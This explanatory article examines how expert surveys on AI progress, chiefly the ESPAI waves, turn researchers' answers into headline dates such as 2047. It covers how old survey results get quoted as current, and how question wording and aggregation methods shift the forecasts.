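# How expert surveys on AI progress age, and how successive waves can be compared and combined

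## The surveys and how their headline dates are calculated

In expert surveys on AI progress, AI researchers estimate when machines will reach particular abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran it with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each round is called a wave, and the questions stay nearly the same from wave to wave. Most people who hear about the results hear only a single forecast year.

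A reader in December 2026 can easily come across the claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047. PYMNTS ran a similar headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, and an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still gives 2047 as the "median estimate" from a survey of AI researchers. To interpret that date, the reader needs to know who was surveyed and when.

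The 2047 date comes from the 2023 wave, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes together with the 2022 wave. The 2,778 participants responded between 5 and 24 October 2023, so their opinions are now a little over three years old. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). Only 1,714 of them answered the question behind the 2047 date. Another 774 answered a closely related question about occupations, and their answers gave a date of 2116.

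The respondents know AI research, but that doesn't mean they know how to forecast it. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid $50 for a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes, so as not to attract mainly people with strong views. About 15% responded. Many of the answers are therefore probably quick judgments by well-informed people rather than settled convictions.

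### Six surveys

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a predecessor to ESPAI. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom emailed 549 people in four groups: participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 170 who replied, the largest group, 72, came from the general-intelligence conferences, so the results are to a fair extent the opinion of that community. Müller and Bostrom describe those conferences' participants as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence.

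*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first ESPAI wave, which used a more clearly defined population: everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. A technical error had removed some questions for part of that sample, so the researchers sent out a corrected version in March 2020.

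| Survey | Fieldwork | First release | Journal or book | Population | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Nov 2012 – May 2013 | 2014 (short version) | 2016 (book chapter) | Participants of three conferences, Greek AI association, 100 most-cited authors | 170 | 2040 (looser definition) |
| ESPAI 2016 | 3 May – 28 June 2016 | 2017 | July 2018 | NIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 2061 |
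| Zhang and colleagues | 16 Sept – 13 Oct 2019; 10–14 March 2020 | June 2022 | – | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 296 in the forecasting analysis | 2060 (looser definition) |
| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June – 3 Aug 2022 | 2022 | Oct 2025 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5–24 Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | Oct 2025 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Not yet released | – | – | – | – |

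HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, the surveys' term for what newspapers call human-level AI. The fieldwork column shows how old the opinions are. The two columns to its right can make a survey look much newer than it is. The clearest example is the 2022 wave, which was published in a journal more than three years after its respondents answered.

The 2024 results would be the natural replacement for the 2047 figure. AI Impacts announced in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". The page still had that notice in June 2026, and the results do not seem to have come out since.

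### What respondents had to imagine

ESPAI respondents were told that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fuller wording used in 2022 and 2023 excluded tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and added: "Think feasibility, not adoption." HLMI would therefore exist if machines could do all the work, even if law or habit kept people in their jobs. This milestone is more demanding than the term "human-level AI" suggests, because a machine that matched a competent professional in most fields would still fall short of it.

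The second question, which produced the 2116 date, asks about full automation of labor (FAOL). It defines FAOL as the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built" to do the work better and at lower cost than people. Respondents put FAOL and HLMI decades apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One would expect the two dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. However, the two questions were introduced differently. Before the HLMI question, respondents were told to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question did not include this assumption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among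 the last to be automated.

The two surveys outside the series asked about easier milestones. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Other things being equal, people should expect an easier milestone sooner, as Grace and colleagues pointed out when they tightened the 2012–13 definition for their own 2016 survey. The dates in the last column of the table therefore refer to different events and can't be read as a trend.

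ESPAI also includes questions about when narrow tasks will become feasible. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and each respondent forecast dates for four of them. A task counts as feasible if a leading, well-funded lab that decided to build a system for it would need under a year. No lab has to have done the task or want to do it, so the forecasts are awkward to score later, because a missing demonstration does not prove that the task was infeasible.

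All the timing questions come in two versions, and each respondent is randomly assigned one version for the whole survey. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that HLMI will exist within a set number of years, such as 20. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until that probability reaches a set level, such as 50%. In every wave, respondents have given later dates in the fixed-years version, although someone with fully worked-out beliefs would read both answers off the same curve of probability over time.

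### From three answers to one year

In the 2023 wave, each respondent gave only three numbers about HLMI, either the years in which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, or the probabilities that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each answer pairs a year with a probability, so the three answers are points on that person's cumulative distribution, the curve showing the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each year.

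The analysts then fill in the rest of the curve. They use a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, with one parameter for the shape and another for the scale, which stretches the curve over a shorter or longer period. Write F(t) for the height of such a curve t years after the survey. For each respondent the computer searches for the shape and scale that minimise the sum of squared errors over the three answers:

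(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the respondent's years and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the corresponding probabilities. The gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can fit two of the respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also points out that respondents typed numbers into text fields and never saw the curves that analysts later attributed to them. Because every gamma curve rises toward 100%, the method cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come.

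Next comes the averaging. For each future year the analysts take the mean of all the individual probabilities:

M(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

This mean curve, M(t), is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%. In the 2023 wave, the curve for HLMI crossed 50% 24 years after the survey, which gives a headline date of 2047.

People want to know a year, but a few enormous answers can distort an average of years. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw 2023 answers, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point for HLMI 20 years away, while the mean of the same answers was 1,310 years. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers because no probability can exceed 100%.

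To illustrate the recipe, suppose that only two people, Ana and Ben, had taken the 2023 survey. Ana puts the chance of HLMI at 10% within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Ben gives 25, 60 and 120 years for the same probabilities. Gamma curves with a shape of 3, and a scale of about 3.7 years for Ana and 22.4 for Ben, come within one percentage point of all six answers.

| Years after the survey | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Mean |
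|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 26% |
| 20 | 90% | 6% | 48% |
| 22 | 93% | 8% | 50% |
| 40 | over 99% | 26% | 63% |
| 60 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |

The mean reaches 50% after about 22 years, and the press release would read "experts see a 50% chance by 2045". But Ana is nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived by then, and Ben thinks it very unlikely. The midpoint between their own 50% dates would be 35 years, not 22. Some of the 1,714 real respondents will have a 50% point near 2047, but the method does not require any to.

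The example also shows why a change in the headline date can be a misleading measure of a change in opinion. If Ben became more sceptical and moved his 50% point from 60 years to 100, with his other answers stretched in proportion, the headline would move by only about four years, to 26. If Ana instead moved hers from 10 years to 20, the headline would jump to 33. Ana's change has more effect because she had given the next few decades much more probability than Ben had, so she had more to take away. The effect is less extreme with thousands of respondents, but equal shifts in people's own dates can still have very unequal effects on the published one.

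The surveys outside the ESPAI series used other methods to calculate their dates. Müller and Bostrom reported the median year given for a 50% chance, leaving out the seven respondents who ticked "never". This gave 2040, whereas the mean of the same answers was 2081. Zhang and colleagues fitted gamma curves, as the ESPAI surveys did, but took the median shape and the median scale across respondents instead of averaging the probabilities.

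Published plots of the ESPAI forecasts show a shaded 95% confidence band around the mean curve. In 2023 the band was narrow, even though the experts did not broadly agree. Grace and colleagues made the 2016 band by bootstrapping: they drew a new sample at random from the actual respondents, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, recomputed the mean curve, repeated this 10,000 times, and kept the middle 95% of the results. The band therefore measures how much the mean would vary if different researchers from the same pool had replied. It gets narrower with more respondents, however much they disagree. With a thousand copies of Ana and a thousand of Ben, the band at year 22 would extend less than two percentage points either side of 50%, even though none of them gave 50% as their forecast.

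The real respondents disagree widely, as Ana and Ben do. Among those asked in 2023 for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but Adamczewski's figures put the 15th percentile at 4% and the 85th at 75%. He notes that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that their published band is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

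### Two senses of aging

A forecast like this has a horizon, the number of years from the survey to the event, and a target date, the calendar year this implies. For HLMI in the 2023 wave, the horizon was 24 years and the target date was 2047. The two are interchangeable only at the time of the survey. Someone who writes in December 2026 that experts think HLMI is 24 years away has moved the target date to 2050 without any new survey data. Keeping the 2047 date shortens the horizon to 21 years, which is what the respondents' answers implied. Müller and Bostrom also remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever one asks. If so, the horizon stays the same and the target date moves a year later every year.

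People may call a survey out of date because the experts have since changed their minds, as in the headline of a November 2026 *Defense One* story, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). They may also mean that events have overtaken the forecast. Todd (2026) makes this complaint in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress.

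Whether a forecast has failed and whether expert opinion has changed are separate questions. Researchers may go on repeating a forecast that events have already contradicted, especially if it concerns a part of the field they do not follow. They may also abandon one that nothing has refuted. Short of HLMI actually arriving, no event of 2026 can show that a 50% chance by 2047 was wrong, yet the people who gave that answer might give a very different one today. We can test a forecast by comparing it with what machines can now do, but we have to survey the experts again to learn whether their opinion has changed.

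A survey can be repeated with new people or with the same people. A repeated cross-section, such as ESPAI, puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. It can show that the average answer has changed, but part of the change may come from different people answering. A panel returns to the same individuals, so any change comes from their own answers, but it loses everyone who does not reply a second time. Zhang and colleagues used both methods in 2019. Besides surveying a new sample, they wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match usable answers from both years for 49 of them.

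## How old results are quoted as current in the press and in research

Readers can't tell how old a forecast is unless they know when the experts answered, and reports of surveys often omit that date. The clearest example is the 2023 wave of ESPAI, whose answers made the news twice, almost two years apart.

### One survey, two releases

The last respondents answered on 24 October 2023. AI Impacts released the results in early January 2024 as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Its announcement said that people had answered in October, fourteen months after the previous wave. The press reacted within days. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* appeared on 4 January, ten weeks after fieldwork ended. Gizmodo reported that the researchers had conducted the study in December. This two-month error does little harm, but writers later made larger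 ones by again treating the release date as the date of the answers.

The peer-reviewed version of the survey by Grace and colleagues came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, 21 months after the preprint. That month PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and technology, reported that researchers had released the survey "this month". This was true of the journal article, but PYMNTS did not mention that the answers were from October 2023, so a reader would assume they were from 2025. The date was easy to find, since the abstract opens with "In October 2023".

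| Event | Date | Time since the last answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork ends | 24 October 2023 | – |
| Preprint and first press reports | Early January 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Journal version and PYMNTS report | October 2025 | 2 years |
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the 2047 date | April 2026 | 2½ years |

Without the fieldwork date, readers will also misread other numbers in the PYMNTS report. It states that the forecast date for human-level AI had become 13 years earlier compared with 2022. A reader who thinks the experts answered in October 2025 will assume this shift took three years, when it took about fourteen months. The report also mentions a 10% chance of such systems by 2027, which was about four years away when the experts answered but about two years away at most for a reader in October 2025. This makes the forecast look much bolder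 than it was.

The more serious misunderstanding is about what the experts had seen. They took the survey before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A reader in October 2025 could conclude that they knew all about these models and still expected to wait until 2047.

The description of the survey's size also went out of date. PYMNTS called it the largest survey of AI experts to date, and Grace and colleagues make the same claim in the journal version, qualified with "to our knowledge". The claim was reasonable in January 2024, but by April 2025 a team at University College London had reported a survey of 4,260 AI researchers, about 50% more. By its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts had changed the wording to the largest "at the time".

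A journalist can prevent all this with one sentence, as press coverage of the London survey shows. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) warned readers near the top that the survey dated from the previous summer, before reasoning models arrived. The survey was then less than a year old. The PYMNTS report had no such warning, though the answers it covered were two years old.

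### A 2025 date for answers from 2012

The paper reporting Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey went up on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, in August 2025, more than twelve years after the last answers came in. Anyone who takes the year from the arXiv record will now cite it as "Müller and Bostrom (2025)".

The abstract dates the questionnaire to 2012/2013, so a careful reader will not be misled. But it also describes the aim as finding out what probability the best experts "currently assign" to high-level machine intelligence, and it puts the 50% point at around 2040–2050. Next to a journal article from October 2025 that gives a date of 2047, this can look like a second 2025 paper independently confirming that experts agree on the 2040s. The two groups answered more than ten years apart, came from different communities and were asked about different milestones, and the earlier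 group's milestone was easier to reach. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence of what anyone thought in 2025.

Academic citation makes it easy, even for careful writers, to mistake old survey results for current ones. An author-and-year reference gives a paper's publication date, which is good enough for most research but works badly for surveys of opinion about a fast-moving field. For example, "Grace and colleagues (2025)" is now the correct reference for answers that researchers gave in October 2023.

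### Waiting for the 2024 wave

Old results would matter less if new ones still replaced them quickly. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported preliminary results of the 2022 wave on 4 August, the day after fieldwork ended. The 2023 results took ten weeks, and the delay for the 2024 wave is already at least nearly two years.

Some people have noticed the gap and looked for newer results. On 28 July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking for a survey from 2024 or 2025 on the chance of extremely bad outcomes because two of the surveys they knew of were "a few years old". Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In October 2025 a notice still described them as "coming soon", and a reader has since quoted those words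 in a comment below it and added "bump :)", a common online reminder.

When PYMNTS presented the 2023 wave as new in October 2025, that wave was still the newest that anyone outside the project could read. There are more recent surveys of AI researchers, but they are not part of the series and cannot directly replace its numbers. The London team, for example, did its fieldwork in summer 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but that finding doesn't provide a new date to replace 2047.

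The delay is a pity, partly because the organisers have a good argument for releasing results before peer review. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that journal publication is slow and costly, and that results of this kind "are much more interesting sooner than later". She adds that the nearly identical 2016 survey had passed peer review at the same journal, so reviewers had in effect already approved the method.

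Waiting for peer review would have gained readers little in this case, even though the reviewers who approved the 2016 questionnaire had not checked the new questions or the analysis of the new data. The main figures in the preprint, including 2047 and 2116, were the same after review. If the organisers had held everything back until October 2025, the results would have been two years old when anyone first saw them. Early release does give the same answers a second publication date and a second round of news, but printing the fieldwork date each time would remedy that.

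### "Half of AI researchers"

Another figure that became famous in 2023 came from the previous survey wave. The claim is that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will drive humanity to extinction.

The claim's best-known source is a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology. The podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is dated 24 March 2023. Sundin (2023) traced several prominent repetitions of the claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check dated 9 May 2023. He wrote that the claim had been circulating since late 2022 and gained momentum with Harris's talk. By the time of his fact-check, the physicist Max Tegmark had used it in *Time*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had told readers of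 the *New York Times* about "over 700 top academics".

The number comes from one question in the 2022 wave, about how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sundin reports that 162 people answered and exactly half of them, 81, put the probability at 10% or more.

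People dropped parts of that question as they repeated the claim. Harris kept the loss of control but left out disempowerment, a broader category that could include futures in which people survive. Tegmark's sentence in *Time* left out both. BroBible's headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, also dropped the 10%. The headline sounds more alarming, but taken literally it is a much weaker claim, since anyone who gives extinction any chance at all believes that AI "could" cause it.

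Sundin's main criticism is that only 162 of the 4,271 people invited answered this question, which he calculates as a response rate of 4%. He argues that nobody should draw far-reaching conclusions from their answers. He also corrects Harari by noting that far fewer than the survey's 738 respondents answered the question.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that respondents did not skip the question. To fit more questions into a short survey, the organisers showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In the 2023 wave, the FAQ's example, 96% of people who saw a typical question answered it. The extinction question had three versions that year, and nearly every respondent answered one of them. Someone who looks up the count for a single version could easily think that most people had refused to answer.

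Grace is right on this point. If the organisers choose at random who sees a question, a small number of answers makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 81 out of 162, the usual 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the share among all the 2022 respondents would probably have been between 42% and 58%, and "about half" is a fair description. The relevant response rate is the 17% for the survey as a whole. Random assignment can't show whether the other 83% would have answered similarly, and Grace lists this kind of non-response bias among the survey's real limitations.

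Sundin also raises a stronger objection. The organisers asked another 149 people a very similar question, about "future AI advances" causing the same outcomes, without mentioning a loss of control, and the median answer was 5% instead of 10%. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the broader question should get the higher number. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The 10% version is the one that spread, but someone writing about half of AI researchers could have used "at least a 5% chance" on equally good evidence.

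A third question supports nearly the same claim. Respondents divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that nearly half of them gave the worst category 10% or more. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with this result, giving it as 48% of respondents in a 2022 survey of 738 people. With 559 answers, this question is a better basis for the claim than the one with 162. However, the supplement doesn't mention that respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to that assumption in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*,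 saying that not every AI researcher accepts it.

The supplement also quotes a remark from 2024, so it was still leading with the 2022 wave after the 2023 results had come out. It does give the year, and the newer figures would have changed little. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But nobody could have known that the old number was still roughly right without looking up the later wave.

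### Why the old figures last

People still quote old figures partly because the 2024 results are missing, but the 2022 figures stayed in use even when newer ones were available. Convenience probably matters too, since a single year is easy to remember and, unlike a probability curve, fits in a headline or the first line of an introduction.

In a small test in 2024, Adamczewski checked which figures from the 2023 survey appeared in the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing its preprint. Eleven gave no numbers from the survey, one gave only the extinction risk, and one gave only the forecasts for two narrow tasks. The other seven gave a date for human-level performance. Six of these gave the HLMI date alone, one gave both HLMI and FAOL, and none gave FAOL alone. The six include papers on law, real interest rates and people's willingness to use AI for self-improvement,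 so authors well outside AI research were citing the HLMI date.

Seven papers is a small sample. If a third of all such citations gave only the FAOL date, a random sample of seven would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, since it followed Google Scholar's ordering, and two of the 20 entries look like versions of the same article. The count can support the modest conclusion that authors prefer the HLMI date, which is 69 years earlier than the FAOL one. It can't show how often they present old answers as current, because Adamczewski did not record whether they mentioned the fieldwork date, and the survey was only about a year old at the time.

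He concludes that a single headline number will spread whatever the organisers do, and that publishing the two dates side by side will do little to prevent this. He would rather give readers one combined result that reflects both questions. That might well produce a better headline, but people could still repeat it for years without saying when the experts answered.

A forecast for 2047 looks much the same in 2026 as it did in 2023, so readers can't tell from the date that it is old. By contrast, a forecast that something will happen by 2025 is obviously old in 2026, and readers will check whether it came true.

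Copying from secondary sources also introduces errors. BroBible took its number from Harris's talk, and a talk is a poor source for a question's exact wording or the number of people who answered it. Readers who rely on PYMNTS for the 2023 wave have the same problem. PYMNTS also attributes the late FAOL date to "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation", although both questions asked about feasibility and told respondents to disregard adoption. Readers would have to open the original paper to discover that mistake or the missing October 2023 date.

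## How wording and aggregation change the answer within a single survey

The HLMI date can differ between two survey waves even if no expert has changed their mind, because it also depends on how the question is worded and how the answers are combined. Both effects can be measured within a single survey. The organisers of each ESPAI wave put different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups in the same few weeks, and other researchers have since recalculated the dates from the same answers using other methods. Some of the resulting differences are larger than the 13 years by which the published HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023.

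### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 wave, the combined curve for the 875 people who named years (the fixed-probabilities framing) reached 50% for HLMI after 17 years, in 2040. The curve for the 837 people who gave probabilities (the fixed-years framing) reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. Because respondents were split at random, the two groups should hold much the same views on average. With more than 800 people in each group, chance could hardly produce a gap this large, so the remaining explanation is the wording.

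The gap appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve fitting doesn't explain it. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. In the fixed-years group, the median answers were 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years, so each probability came twice as late. The pattern also holds for a much more concrete question about when the job of retail salesperson will be automated. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of automation no more than 20 years away, but the median probability that the fixed-years group gave for 20 years was only 50%.

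In 2022 the two framings gave 29 and 46 years, according to Grace, again a gap of 17 years. For 2016, a regression by Grace and colleagues implies that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the time to HLMI by about 29%. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, it appears to have shortened forecasts by about 43%. They write 57%, but this looks like a slip. Their coefficient of −0.57 applies to the logarithm of the forecast, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the forecasts were 57% as long, not 57% shorter.

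Nobody knows which framing comes closer to what respondents believe, or whether most of them have a settled belief. In their report on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues noted that earlier research on forecasting had found the same discrepancy without showing which version is more accurate, and they averaged over both. One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities question assumes the chance will reach 90% some day. Respondents who doubt this have to type "never", whereas in the fixed-years version they can just enter low probabilities. This can't be the full explanation, because the gap is just as clear among people near the middle of each group, who are not doubters.

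The published 2047 date therefore depends on the even split between framings. Surveying the same population of experts in the same three weeks would have produced a date of 2040 if everyone had received the fixed-probabilities version, and 2057 if everyone had received the fixed-years version.

### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is far larger, and it has appeared in all three published waves.

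| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap at 50% | Gap at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 11 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 21 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 10 years |

(Some texts give the 2016 date for FAOL as 2136, probably because the abstract of the original paper rounds 122 years to 120.)

Machines that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, but the forecast dates for FAOL are later.

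The raw answers allow a rough check on how much of the gap could come from the clause about undisrupted science, which only the HLMI question had. In the fixed-years group, the average chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. If the clause were the only reason for the difference, and a disruption would rule out full automation entirely, respondents would have to put the chance of undisrupted science at about 12/35, which leaves about a two-in-three chance of serious disruption within 20 years. The ten-year answers, 18% and 6%, imply the same chance of disruption within a single decade. AI researchers seem unlikely to believe this. A more ordinary 10% chance of disruption would lower the 35% to about 31%, so the clause probably explains only a small part of the gap.

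The preceding questions are a more promising explanation, especially the one that asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to give a date for it. In 2023 they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). FAOL cannot come before the occupation they named can be automated, so their date for that occupation was in effect their earliest possible date for FAOL. Someone answering the HLMI question has no such hard case in mind and may think of more typical tasks.

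The word "occupation" could also affect the answers by itself. It may call to mind responsibility, trust and dealings with customers, which a list of tasks leaves out, and some people may have counted these despite instructions to consider only feasibility. The 2023 data can't separate this effect from that of the preceding questions, because everyone who forecast FAOL had answered those first. The organisers could separate the two by skipping the preceding questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

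Not every change of wording matters this much. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question on the priority of AI safety research saw an extra example, about bias in AI models, and their answers did not differ detectably from the rest. Wording had an intermediate effect on the questions about human extinction. In 2023 the version about a loss of control again had a median of 10% and the broader one 5%, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives closer means, of 19.4% and 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and Grace remarked of the 2022 results that the median lay near the divide between 5% and 10%, so a few different answers can double the median while barely changing the mean.

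### Recalculating the 2023 forecast

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis used the same 2023 answers but converted them into a date differently. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, credited it with "several improvements over the earlier analysis" in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Three changes affected the numbers: Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. The table compares his result with the original method's result for each question.

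| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method, as rerun by Adamczewski | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date is 26 years later than the published one for HLMI. His 20% date is 17 years later, but his 80% date is seven years earlier. His curve is therefore steeper, rising from 20% to 80% in 55 years instead of 79.

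The type of curve hardly affects the aggregate forecast, even though some of the gamma curves fit very badly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve puts that chance at 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. In the worst cases, the curve passes through two of the respondent's points and misses the third. Adamczewski tried flexible curves that pass through all three points, other standard families of curves, and a measure of error that penalises such misses more heavily, but the aggregate forecast barely moved. His best explanation is that most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand the result. It probably helps that, in the bad fits he shows, the missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one, so the curve still matches the respondent's 50% date.

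Switching from the mean to the median has a much larger effect, though mostly at the two ends of the curve. Imagine five respondents who give these probabilities for HLMI:

| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 3% | 40% | 90% |
| Third | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Fourth | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| Fifth | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| **Mean** | **20%** | **50%** | **80%** |
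| **Median** | **5%** | **50%** | **95%** |

Four of the five think HLMI unlikely within ten years, but the fifth person's 80% raises the mean to 20%, while the median is 5%. Within 60 years, four are nearly certain of it, and the first person's 20% lowers the mean to 80%, well below the median. The two cross at 50%. When most answers are close together at one end of the scale and a few lie far away, those few pull the mean away from the median, which stays near the majority.

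The real answers behave in much the same way. In all the comparisons Adamczewski plots, the median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it. He notes that his method gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones for HLMI and FAOL separately, so the move from 2047 to 2073 must come almost entirely from merging the two questions. Merging alone would have pushed the 80% date beyond 2110, because FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843 by the original method. Taking medians brings the date back to 2103.

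The median isn't obviously the better choice, and Adamczewski rates his confidence in it as "very low". He chose it for technical convenience, because taking the median probability in each year produces the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, which is not true of the mean. But the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, with few in between. If a small number of people switched clusters, the median could change a lot, while the mean would change only slightly.

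Adamczewski considered a third kind of average, the geometric mean of odds, which gives much more weight to very confident forecasts. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. With this average, a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% forces the whole group's forecast to the same extreme. Many respondents gave such answers, so Adamczewski had to cap extreme answers before he could calculate it. He found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the ordinary mean when answers are capped at 10% and 90%. He considers this a severe restriction, given that the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% points.

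### Does it make sense to merge the two questions?

Adamczewski defends merging the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single date, 2073, though critics can object that the two questions differ and that 2073 answers neither. He argues that a useful result requires some merging, and that science always involves combining things that are only partly alike. He concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable" because it depends so heavily on the wording, and he wants the separate results to stay available. He also points out that the earlier analyses had already merged different questions by pooling the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Anyone who rejects merging on principle therefore has to give up the 2047 date as well.

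This is a good reply to someone who defends 2047 as a straightforward answer, but the two mergers differ somewhat. Both framings concern the same event under the same assumption, whereas HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and only one of them assumes undisrupted science. It is therefore unclear what has a 50% chance of happening by 2073, and under what conditions. Adamczewski also chose to weight the two questions equally, by resampling the smaller FAOL group. Counting every answer once would have produced an earlier date, because the HLMI answers were earlier and more than twice as numerous.

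The merged forecast is still useful as a warning that 2047 is only one of the dates these researchers gave. Adamczewski would prefer that people not quote a 50% date alone. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. For measuring change between waves, though, a separate series for each question is safer, because a merged date could stay the same while the answers to the two questions moved in opposite directions.

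### The 2016 answers under a second method

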